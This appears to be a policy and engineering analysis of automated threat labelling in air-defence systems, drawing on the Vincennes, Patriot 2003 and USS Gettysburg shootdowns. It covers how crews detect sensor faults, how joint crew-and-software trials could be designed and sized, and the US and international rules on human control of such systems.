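| Missing sources | No radar emissions detected; no answer by radio; no friendly aircraft close enough to look |
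| What would strengthen "hostile" | A sustained descent, or emissions from a fighter's radar |
| What would strengthen "airliner" | A radio reply, a sighting, or confirmation of a delayed departure |

Showing the age of each input matters because the F-14 tag looked the same three minutes after the operator entered it. Showing the source would let an officer see that the tag, the announcement and the IFF reading were all one piece of evidence.

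When a source is missing, the display should explain what its silence would mean. The crew had checked the airline timetable, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late. Investigators counted five radio warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the international one, which ships had instructions to use for commercial aircraft. They thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the international frequency. An entry reading "No answer; pilot may not be listening" is longer but less misleading than "No answer" alone, which the crew could take as a refusal.

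If reading such a panel takes 10 seconds, a crew with 45 seconds for judgement has time to read it, but the invented crew with a damaged radar and only 5 seconds does not. The panel should therefore open with one line stating the weakest evidence, such as "type rests on one old IFF reply". With 20 tracks on the screen, reading every panel would take more than three minutes, so the software would have to show panels only for tracks close to a firing decision. This filtering creates a new risk, because the crew would have no reason to look for a panel that the software wrongly hid.

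A panel also needs a way to detect that a source has failed. It can easily report a lost network, but a misaligned radar still sends complete and current data. Suppose an aid is right 98 per cent of the time when its sensors are healthy and 60 per cent when there is a fault, and a fault is present 8 per cent of the time. Overall, the aid is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a warning light is on for 80 per cent of the time that a fault is present and 5 per cent of the time that the sensors are healthy.

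| Warning light | Share of the time | Chance that a fault is present | Aid is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 89% | 2% | 97% |
| On | 11% | 58% | 76% |

The light is useful because, when a fault may be present, 76 per cent is a much better estimate of the aid's accuracy than 95 per cent. But a crew should not automatically ignore the aid when the light is on. If the operators are right 70 per cent of the time alone, they would get 6 fewer labels right in every 100 by ignoring it. Ignoring it would help only if they could confirm the fault, because the aid would then be right 60 per cent of the time.

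In Adams's ship-recognition study, a recogniser that was right 60 per cent of the time still helped people choose among seven types. Hawley and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder that an aid right less than 75 per cent of the time is worse than none, but this does not always hold. It is more useful to compare how well the same operators perform with and without the aid on the same degraded data.

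### The Army's follow-up to the Patriot shootdowns

After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army Research Laboratory team worked with the Patriot force for five years. John Hawley describes the results in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). One equipment change was a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement and replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby. The setting delays each engagement by the time an operator needs to consent. The team was mildly surprised to find that each design change altered procedures and so required more training.

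The Army's board of inquiry had criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley and colleagues found that a new officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire after about eight months and an enlisted assistant after about nine, while the comparison groups took much longer.

| Job | Time to full qualification |
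|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

These estimates date from the mid-2000s, and the American Patriot figures come from conversations with experts. The Israeli total includes service in more junior posts. The comparison shows that two organisations with similar tasks considered eight or nine months far too short, but it includes no error rates, so it does not show that the longer courses prevent shootdowns. The researchers also cite an estimate that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. Eight months of 40-hour weeks would provide about 1,400 hours, even if the trainee spent all of them at the console.

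The quality of those hours matters too. The team argued for deliberate practice, in which a trainee works on specific weaknesses with an expert who gives immediate feedback. Running through a scenario without close supervision does not count, because a trainee can reach the right answer by following an unreliable label that happened to be correct, and nobody will notice unless an instructor asks for the trainee's reasons.

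The team demonstrated this method with an operational Patriot unit, using prototype lessons taught by experienced operators. Hawley, who belonged to the team that designed the training, reports that it worked well and that participants received it well, but he gives no numbers. The Army then let units acquire extra training equipment but made little effort to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Equipment is easier to obtain than expert instructors, who have to leave operational posts to teach.

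### Practice with failing aids

The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot exercises include confusing scenarios with surprises. The Vincennes investigators had similarly suggested that some drones in live missile exercises imitate airliners, including their transponder codes, and fly close to simulated attackers.

The Vincennes's crew trained with Aegis for a full year, including in simulated combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. In one exercise, the crew had to pick out attacking aircraft from normal air traffic near a base in the Philippines. The ship deployed early and missed two further exercises that prepared crews for the Middle East, but the investigators still judged the crew adequately trained. Its members had never been in combat, and the investigators thought that stress and fixation on one task may have played a major role in the incident.

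In the space-capsule study by Manzey and colleagues, encountering a failure affected people's later behaviour more than a run of correct advice did, which is evidence that practice with failures works. Lee and See, whose work Hawley and colleagues review, recommend teaching operators how reliable the automation should be, what causes its errors, and in which situations those causes arise. Bode and Watts also want operators to understand a system's known weaknesses, but warn that training is "not a panacea".

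Instructors who have crews practise with many failures can easily make them suspicious of the aid in general. Suppose a crew follows 50 per cent of the aid's wrong labels and rejects 1 per cent of its correct ones. After such practice, the crew follows only 20 per cent of the wrong labels but rejects 5 per cent of the correct ones. The table gives the crew's errors per 1,000 tracks, of which the aid mislabels 10 with healthy sensors and 300 with a sensor fault.

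| Crew | Errors, healthy sensors | Errors, sensor fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the practice | 15 | 157 |
| After it, suspicious all the time | 52 | 95 |
| After it, suspicious only during a fault | 15 | 95 |

A crew that is always suspicious makes fewer errors overall only if a fault is present more than about 37 per cent of the time. When faults are rarer, constant suspicion leads to more errors, mainly because the crew rejects correct labels. It is better to teach the crew which signs of a fault should change its behaviour. Researchers call this situation-specific trust. Hawley and colleagues doubt that even well-prepared operators can always achieve it in the time available.

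Scenarios also have to vary. If every exercise repeats the false missile track of 2003, the crew learns to recognise that track and may miss a frozen display or a misplaced IFF reply. Instructors can present the same fault in different ways and include runs in which a warning light comes on but the label is right. This takes more preparation than a fixed drill and still cannot cover faults nobody has anticipated.

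### Practice without the aid

A crew that must ignore a faulty recogniser needs to be able to classify tracks without it, but automation can keep people from learning how. Hawley and colleagues summarise Klein's argument that data-filtering software hides the cues experts use and keeps beginners from learning them. A Patriot trainee who sees only finished labels may never learn how a descending aircraft differs from a missile in speed, height and path.

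One way to train operators is to start with simple tracks and no automatic labels, then add traffic, and introduce the aid last. Hawley and colleagues treat the need for this as an open research question. The capsule experiment gives only weak evidence that using an aid erodes manual skill. The stronger argument for this training is that an operator with no independent way to judge a track can only repeat the aid's label.

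Manual practice takes time from other training. If a unit has four hours a week on the simulator and spends one without the aid, it loses a quarter of its practice with the full system. Even with manual practice, a crew could not classify every track by hand in a large raid. But the practice also shows how accurate the crew is on degraded data without the aid, which the crew needs to know to decide whether a damaged aid is still worth following.

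All of these skills fade over time, and units lose them when the people who have them leave. Hawley found that Patriot units had high staff turnover, partly because of two wars but largely because of the Army's routine personnel system. Operators often moved on before they had enough experience to do the job well, so units repeatedly had to start again with new ones.

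## Testing and authorising the crew and the system together

Better displays and training should help a crew catch wrong labels, but an army can find out how often the crew catches them only by testing the crew and the software together. The US Army did not do this with Patriot before the 2003 war.

### Why separate tests are not enough

Suppose testers run 1,000 harmless tracks through a recogniser with a faulty sensor, and it labels 100 of them hostile. Operators who see the same tracks without its labels call 200 of them hostile. In service, the crew will fire only if the recogniser and the operator both classify a track as hostile. The table shows how many harmless tracks the crew would fire at under four assumptions, all of which fit the separate test results.

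| Assumption | Harmless tracks fired at |
|---|---|
| The recogniser and the operators are never wrong about the same track | 0 |
| Their errors are unrelated | 20 |
| Their errors are unrelated, but seeing the label persuades operators to accept half the wrong labels they would otherwise reject | 60 |
| The operators are wrong about every track the recogniser gets wrong | 100 |

A planner who multiplied the two error rates would expect 20. The true number could easily be higher, because a damaged radar gives the same poor data to the recogniser and the operator. Also, a test of unaided operators cannot measure how a label influences an operator's judgement.

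Requiring the recogniser and the operator to agree that a track is hostile also increases misses. If the recogniser misses 10 per cent of hostile tracks and unaided operators miss 20 per cent, together they will miss between 20 and 30 per cent, even if the recogniser's label doesn't influence the operators.

### Laying out a trial

A joint trial should use whole crews at their own consoles, with the usual mix of experience. Testing hand-picked experts would give a misleading result for a force that puts inexperienced people in key positions, as the Patriot units did in 2003.

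Test traffic should be realistic, which makes hostile tracks scarce. If one track in 200 is hostile, testers need 60,000 tracks to show crews 300 hostile ones. They can run two kinds of session, long watches with mostly friendly traffic and short raids with many missiles, and report the results separately. Mixing the two and correcting the percentages afterwards would not work well, because crews who have just seen many missiles are more ready to fire.

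Testers should introduce each fault alone and then in combination. Several faults coincided in the Tornado shootdown, and a crew might have coped with any one of them. Six faults make 15 pairs, so testers may have to choose the pairs most likely to occur, such as a lost data link and missing IFF codes when communications equipment has not arrived.

Testers should tell the crew about some faults in advance and not about others. Suppose crews fire at 2 per cent of friendly aircraft when they know that IFF is down and at 12 per cent when they don't. Then they can handle the fault but need a better warning. If the figure is 12 per cent either way, a warning light won't help, and the crews need different procedures or training. Some sessions should also include a false warning of a fault, to show whether crews abandon a working aid too readily.

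Finally, the trial needs a comparison group of crews who work on the same degraded data without the aid. Testers can also run the software without a crew. Comparing both sets of results with those of crews using the aid shows whether the crew improves on the software and whether the aid helps the crew during a particular fault. Different crews should see each scenario with and without the aid, because a crew may remember a raid it has already seen.

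### What to measure

| Measure | How testers can record it |
|---|---|
| False alarms | Share of harmless tracks the crew fires at |
| Misses | Share of hostile tracks the crew fails to engage in time |
| Tracks nobody judged | Share that reach the firing deadline without a human check |
| Time to notice a fault | From the start of the fault to the crew's first report or change of behaviour |
| Time to stop an engagement | From the first contrary evidence to the moment the weapon can no longer hit |
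| Recovery | From the end of the fault until labels and error rates return to normal |

Average detection times can hide the worst cases. If 12 of 20 crews notice a frozen display after an average of 30 seconds and the other 8 never notice, that average leaves out the crews in the most danger. It is better to report how many of the 20 crews noticed before they had to decide whether to fire.

The time to stop an engagement includes the crew's hesitation as well as the equipment's response. In the earlier Patriot-like example, the interceptor took 35 seconds to reach its target. If contrary evidence appears 10 seconds after launch, the crew takes 20 seconds to accept it, and the abort takes 3 seconds, the engagement stops 2 seconds before the interceptor would reach its target. A test of only the abort button would leave out the crew's 20 seconds.

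Recovery can be slow even after a technician has fixed the sensor. Wrong labels may remain on old tracks, and a crew that has just learned to distrust the aid may keep rejecting good advice.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the crew makes an error in a share p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

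(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when p is small

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound is about 1 per cent. Testing six fault conditions to this standard takes about 1,800 clean trials, and the unaided comparison group needs more.

A rule that allows no errors will also reject many good systems. The table shows what happens if testers decide beforehand to allow a few errors and run enough extra trials to keep the same 1 per cent bound. The last column assumes a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the permitted maximum.

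| Errors allowed per condition | Trials per condition | Trials for six conditions | Chance that the good system passes all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1,800 | 17% |
| 1 | 475 | 2,850 | 60% |
| 3 | 775 | 4,650 | 95% |

Testers have to choose the row before they begin. If they run 300 trials, see one error and then decide to continue, the bound no longer holds. If engineers change the software after an error, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

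The trials are also unlikely to be independent. Some crews are better than others, so 30 trials by one crew give less information than one trial by each of 30 crews. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials per crew and r is the correlation between results from the same crew. If ten crews each do 30 trials and r is 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 to 3.9 per cent. Using more crews would help, but the United States and its allies had only 62 Patriot batteries in the 2003 war.

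If each trial takes 20 minutes, 1,800 trials take 600 hours. If a fault appears in only one session in ten, so that crews do not come to expect it, the total is 6,000 hours. Ten simulators, each running 40 hours a week, would need 15 weeks. The fault-free sessions would also show how the crews perform with healthy sensors.

Even this large trial would not show that a system was safe to use around friendly aircraft. A 1 per cent chance of being shot down on each of the 41,000 coalition sorties in 2003 would have meant 410 losses. Patriot actually shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties, and showing that a new system was no worse would take about 61,500 trials without a friendly shootdown. A 1 per cent limit makes sense only for a rare and difficult encounter. If one friendly flight in 1,000 meets a certain fault and the crew wrongly fires in 1 per cent of those cases, the fault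 causes one shootdown in 100,000 flights. Commanders therefore need to estimate how often friendly flights will meet each fault, as well as having the trial results.

### Simulation, exercises and combat

Testers can run thousands of these trials in a simulator, which no army could do with live missiles. They can show the same raid to dozens of crews, introduce dangerous faults safely, and know the true identity of every track. They can also run the software without a crew on hundreds of thousands of recorded tracks to find the faults that cause the most errors, then use their limited crew time to test those.

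A simulator can reproduce only the faults its builders thought of. If they model jamming as random noise, 300 trials without a failure provide no evidence about a jammer that creates convincing false aircraft. Crews in a simulator also do not fear for their lives, and few will have spent weeks on uneventful watch beforehand.

A system's performance also depends on location. ARI describes how Project Maven's recogniser, first trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, was of little use for following refugee movements in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images from there. A simulator that used the old images would not have revealed the problem. Testers can use a smaller set of live exercises to check whether the simulation is realistic. If a crew needs 20 seconds to check a track in the simulator and 35 seconds in the field, the simulated results are too optimistic.

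The Pentagon now wants to give more weight to exercises and combat. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up the military's use of autonomous systems. In an October letter, the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

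Combat involves fear and surprise that simulators lack, but it is a poor way to measure rare errors. Even if all 11 US Patriot engagements in 2003 had hit missiles, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of hitting friendly aircraft would still have been 24 per cent. Investigators also may not learn what an unidentified target was, or whether a crew was right to hold fire.

Who judges the results also matters. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a joint task force that would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would give a proposed robotics command its own authority over operational testing, but the bill was not yet law in October. Putting testing and deployment under one commander would let lessons reach crews quickly, but would also give that commander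 a reason to pass the system.

### Faster approvals for counter-drone systems

In September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo that changes how much testing is required before systems that shoot down drones can be used. Officials must give interim or conditional approval when tests indicate "low or manageable risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The military services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also reuse one another's test results when they face the same threat. In *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reported a revised version in November, so some details may have changed.

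The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. This is reasonable after the missed drone at Port Shuaiba, because crews have to work without a better detector while it is being tested.

Reusing a test result makes sense only if the result still applies. A counter-drone system that passed with a working radar may have a very different error rate after the radar loses half its range. A new crew with different procedures can also change the error rate of the crew and system together. Approvers could list the sensor faults and crew training that each test covered, and treat anything outside the list as a new use.

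### What the rules require

Few of the rules that apply to these systems are binding international law, and some of them cover only weapons.

| Rule | Status | Does it reach decision aids? |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Binding law | Yes, when people use them in an attack |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Only as part of a weapon system |
| US joint targeting doctrine | Military guidance | Yes |
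| Political Declaration on military AI | Voluntary commitment | Yes |
| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Under negotiation | Probably not if a person selects the target |
| ARI's certification scheme | Proposal to Congress | Yes, for AI systems the Pentagon buys |

International humanitarian law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. These duties apply whether a person or a machine misidentified the target, but they set no maximum error rate. They exist mainly to protect civilians, so they are relevant to the airliners shot down in 1988 and 2020 but offer little protection to a friendly military aircraft like the Tornado. Rules against friendly fire come mostly from each military's own policy.

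The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It also requires realistic testing, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision, as Patriot and Aegis do, are exempt from the senior review but not from testing.

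The 2023 wording may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum also revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

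The US military's unpublished April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine covers decision aids more directly. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter on the future. The chapter anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not supply them.

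The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision aids as well as weapons. The dozens of states that endorsed it made unenforceable commitments to test military AI throughout its life and to train users in ways that reduce automation bias.

Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Drafts by experts in these talks have included measures against automation bias. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it should be binding.

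The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without settling this either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new protocol. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty.

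The talks concern weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. The Maven Smart System would probably not meet this definition, because people select and approve the targets. A Patriot battery might meet it only when the crew switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode, even though the same sensor fault would produce the same wrong label in both modes.

### The dispute over human approval

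Bode and Watts argue that having a person approve each shot is often not a sufficient safeguard in air defence. They studied 28 air-defence systems and examined several shootdowns in detail. They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators may be unable to deliberate because the system is too fast and complex, and their role has shrunk over decades as militaries handed more tasks to machines. This leaves operators with jobs that are "minimal but impossibly complex". Militaries have come to treat this as normal without openly deciding that it was acceptable.

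Bode and Watts think operators have real control only if they understand how the system works and where it is weak, know what is going on around them, and can question the system's decisions and abort an attack. They want international law to require all this, and they put more weight on control at the moment of use than on designers' earlier choices.

Like the 2003 Patriot record, the shootdowns they chose show how human control can fail, but not how often it works.

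The Pentagon says publicly that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and it told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the new doctrine if the Pentagon is describing current practice and the doctrine applies to the future. But it does not address Bode and Watts's complaint about people who are in the loop and still have no real control.

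Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons whom ARI quotes, offers a better defence of human approval. He argues that a person can often authorise targets without much delay, because modern missiles guide themselves after launch. Approval also makes an identifiable person responsible for the attack. Holding the operator responsible is fair only if they had a real chance to recognise a mistake, and Bode and Watts think air-defence operators are unintentionally "set up to fail".

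Others object that requiring human approval can make a weapon useless, because an enemy may jam the link to its operator. ARI, which wants more human control, calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy, but adds that nobody can call back a weapon without a link after a mistake.

A joint trial can at least show whether the crew's approval improves on the software's labels. Suppose that during a sensor fault the software labels 100 tracks hostile, of which 60 are missiles and 40 are friendly aircraft. The table compares two crews that each reject 10 of the labels.

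| Crew | Friendly aircraft spared | Missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects labels at random | 4 | 6 |
| Can tell some wrong labels from right ones | 8 | 2 |

Both crews approve 90 per cent of the labels, so their recorded approval rates are identical. The first crew rejects the same share of friendly aircraft as of missiles, so its approval adds no judgement. The second crew rejects 20 per cent of the friendly aircraft and about 3 per cent of the missiles. Its check is worth having if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than a quarter as bad as letting a missile through, provided the check does not delay the other shots too long. But the second crew still fires at 32 friendly aircraft, so even a useful human check may be far from sufficient.

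### Certification before purchase

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require AI systems to pass certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to show that their systems meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. Each system would come with a model card, a document listing its training data and known gaps, the conditions developers have tested it in, its known failures, and the uses it is not certified for.

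A commander could see from such a card that nobody has tested a recogniser with a jammed radar or a missing data link. Buyers would learn this while they could still ask for changes or choose another product. ARI argues that by the time a system is in service, design choices have largely fixed how well people can oversee it.

Certification before the contract usually comes too early for a joint trial, because the military has not yet trained crews on the system or connected it to the sensors they will use. Certification at that stage can test the classifier, but the crew would need a second test with it before fielding, and another after any major change to the software or procedures. Project Agincourt's leaders write that their systems "will not be declared ready on paper", which is a good argument against relying on a model card alone.

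ARI also wants a law guaranteeing people at least 5 seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. ARI bases the number partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and says that people gain almost no useful awareness of a situation in under about 3 seconds and that the benefit of extra time levels off after about 7.

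An air-defence operator may have to compare two radar pictures and call a pilot, which takes longer than looking up at a road. The hypothetical crew with the damaged radar had exactly 5 seconds for a check that took 20, so it would comply with the proposed law without being able to finish the check. ARI accepts that 5 seconds is a bare minimum and that operators also need training and good displays. The proposal would also exempt defensive systems that must act without delay, which could include Patriot, even though ARI cites Patriot's accidents to argue for the law.

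Interim approvals could allow early fielding and still ensure proper testing if they were specific enough. An approver might allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles under faults for which crews had passed joint trials, require a person's approval under other faults, and set a deadline for the remaining trials. The approval would also have to name the software version and the crews' training, since a change to either could make the trial results out of date.

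## Handling sensor faults during operations

A system's approval can list the sensor faults that the crew and software handled well in trials, but on duty the crew has to recognise such a fault without help. It then has to work out which threat labels depend on the faulty source, tell everyone who uses them, demand more evidence before firing, find a source that still works, and tell the next shift about the problem. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg had trouble with each of these steps before the ship shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024.

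### The Gettysburg shootdown

Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the warships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On the evening of 21 December the carrier launched its first strikes against the Houthis, an Iran-backed force in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The ships spent several hours defending themselves before the last friendly aircraft came in to land.

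The times below come from *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) and Air Force Times, which both used the redacted investigation that the Navy released in December 2025.

| UTC | Red Sea time (UTC+3) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:15, 21 December | 21:15 | Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16 |
| 18:17 | 21:17 | The strike aircraft launch |
| Just after 21:00 | Just after midnight, 22 December | Link 16 comes back |
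| 21:51 | 00:51 | All the strike aircraft are back; patrol fighters, tankers and a radar aircraft are still flying |
| 23:23 | 02:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:25 | 02:25 | It fires at the first fighter |
| 23:26 | 02:26 | It fires at the second |

Some accounts date the incident to 21 December because they use UTC (Zulu time). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) uses the local date, 22 December. Shukla puts the gap between the shots at about 40 seconds, while WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025) gives 92 seconds. Either could fit the times in the table, which are rounded to the minute.

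Both targets were F/A-18F Super Hornets. The first was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The two airmen ejected just before the missile hit. The second jet was about five nautical miles behind. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, its crew saw the missile's motor burn out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) instead reports that the ship stopped the missile. If that is right, somebody aboard recognised the mistake within seconds. The cruiser also targeted a third fighter, but WVTF reports that someone on the ship yelled "abort" before it fired.

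### Noticing the fault

The crew had warning that its equipment was unreliable. Gettysburg had deployed with known problems in IFF, Link 16 and the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network through which ships and aircraft share radar data. According to Shukla, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven failures a day in Mode 5, the encrypted IFF mode, in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours before the shootdown, IFF failed five times, and the crew reset it each time.

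The screen stayed on during these failures. Investigators quoted by TWZ listed old IFF replies that remained on the display, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, and replies that the system failed to match with CEC tracks. An operator who sees a fighter without a friendly mark cannot tell whether the fighter failed to reply or the ship failed to display the reply. The sailors on duty when Gettysburg fired did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators blamed the error partly on "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, according to Air Force Times.

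To catch an intermittent fault, a crew has to keep repeating the earlier test, in which it queries a known friendly aircraft such as its own helicopter. Suppose IFF fails on average once per hour of working time and stays down until a test reveals the failure and the crew resets it. If the crew tests it every 30 minutes, each failure lasts 15 minutes on average, so IFF is down for 15 of every 75 minutes, or 20 per cent of the time. With IFF down that often, a silent contact in the earlier example is 28 per cent likely to be hostile, compared with 72 per cent when the equipment is working properly. Testing every 5 minutes cuts downtime to 4 per cent.

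Such a test can miss some faults. If the system receives replies but attaches only some of them to the right tracks, the helicopter may appear as friendly while a fighter does not. The crew should therefore also count the aircraft it knows are friendly and compare the total with the number of friendly marks on the screen.

A misaligned radar may give even less warning of a fault. Iran blamed the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020 on a 105-degree direction error, which would make an aircraft 10 kilometres away appear about 16 kilometres from its true position. A crew could find an error that large by asking the airport for the direction of one departing airliner. A one-degree error would shift the same aircraft's displayed position by less than 200 metres, and the crew would need a more distant reference to notice it.

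If Iran's account is right, the crew needed to check the radar's alignment after every move and every return from standby. But Canada's investigators doubted that the crew could have missed such a large error. If they are right, misalignment may not explain the shootdown, and an alignment check might not have prevented it. The case is still a good reason to check a radar's alignment, but it is weak evidence about how often misalignment leads crews to fire.

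### Finding the labels that depend on the fault

Once a crew has found a fault, it needs to know which labels to doubt. It can prepare a list in advance.

| Fault | Labels to doubt | Evidence that may still be good |
|---|---|---|
| IFF fails on and off | "Unknown" or "hostile" labels based on silence, and "friendly" labels based on old replies | Link 16 reports, radio contact, flight path |
| Link 16 drops out | Labels based on the lack of a friendly position report, and friendly symbols that have stopped updating | IFF, the ship's own radar |
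| The ship's radar stops covering a sector | Any track that first appears in that sector when coverage returns | Other ships' radars, the flight schedule |
| The radar aircraft's radar fails | Tracks that only this aircraft was reporting | The ship's own radar |
| A radar is misaligned | Labels based on where an aircraft came from, or whether it is in a safe corridor | Speed, climb or descent |

Gettysburg faced the first four faults within a few hours. Its main air-search radar, the SPY-1, had reduced coverage until shortly before the shots because the ship's helicopter was landing. The E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier group's airborne radar plane, also had radar trouble. Link 16 had come back after its three-hour outage, but its performance was "noticeably degraded", according to investigators quoted by TWZ.

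A crew may forget to treat a loss of radar coverage like a malfunction if the loss was planned. But if the radar stops following a friendly aircraft, the aircraft can reappear as a new track without its earlier label, and it may seem to have come from nowhere, as a low-flying missile would. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, thinks this happened to the Super Hornet. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The radar coverage was then reduced for the helicopter, and when the ship detected the jet again, the crew identified it as an incoming missile.

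Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on sources he did not name, so his details remain unconfirmed. Whether or not he is right, crews can guard against this problem by writing down, before they reduce coverage, which friendly aircraft are in the sector and where each one should be when coverage returns.

Eyer also claims that three kinds of message got stuck in the same Aegis program: Mode 5 replies, identifications based on radio and radar emissions, and the Link 16 messages in which aircraft report their own position and identity. Navy officials later confirmed a software problem affecting IFF, but no public account confirms all three.

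A shared program would make these three sources much less useful as backups for one another. Suppose each source independently fails to identify a friendly aircraft 10 per cent of the time. All three would then fail together for 1 aircraft in 1,000. If the program also blocked all three 2 per cent of the time, they would fail together for about 21 in 1,000. A crew that listed only its sensors would miss this risk, because the list would leave out the program.

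People's expectations also affect labels. Observers on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times, so any aircraft still approaching looked like an enemy. They were in effect identifying aircraft by a flight schedule that was out of date.

A crew that expects a friendly aircraft can also mistake an attacker for it. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. US officials initially suggested that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. Other officials said the base had probably not detected it, perhaps because it flew low. If the first explanation is right, the crew needed to confirm that the approaching drone was the one it expected. If the second is right, there was no track to label, and the base needed better sensors. Because these early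 accounts conflict, Tower 22 is only a possible example of a crew mistaking a hostile drone for a friendly one.

### Telling everyone who uses the labels

The five IFF failures in the last five hours should have led to a warning to the whole strike group. Shukla writes that the crew did not report them upwards, although under standing orders the commander expected all US units to have "fully operable IFF systems". Air Force Times writes that earlier IFF failures went "essentially unaddressed by the strike group", which could mean the group's staff knew about some of them. If so, better reporting alone would not have been enough.

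Navy rules may also make intermittent faults easy to overlook. A Navy publication quoted by Shukla defines an equipment "casualty" as a fault that the crew cannot correct within 48 hours and that affects the unit's main mission. Read literally, this definition excludes an IFF system that fails eleven times a day but recovers after each reset. A better rule would count failures as well as measure their duration. For example, three resets in a day could trigger the same report as one long outage.

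A busy staff would probably start ignoring eleven separate reports a day. One report that stayed in force would be more useful: "Gettysburg's IFF is unreliable. Do not treat silence as evidence until we cancel this message." The other ships would then know what to do without having to follow every reset.

The pilots, too, needed to be warned that the cruiser was having trouble recognising friendly aircraft. Both Super Hornets had switched off their electronic warfare equipment for landing, and the first crew initially thought the missile was aimed at something else. If warned, the pilots could have announced their approach to the cruiser by radio. But this would have added calls to a busy network, and the warning would have had to reach pilots who had been flying for hours.

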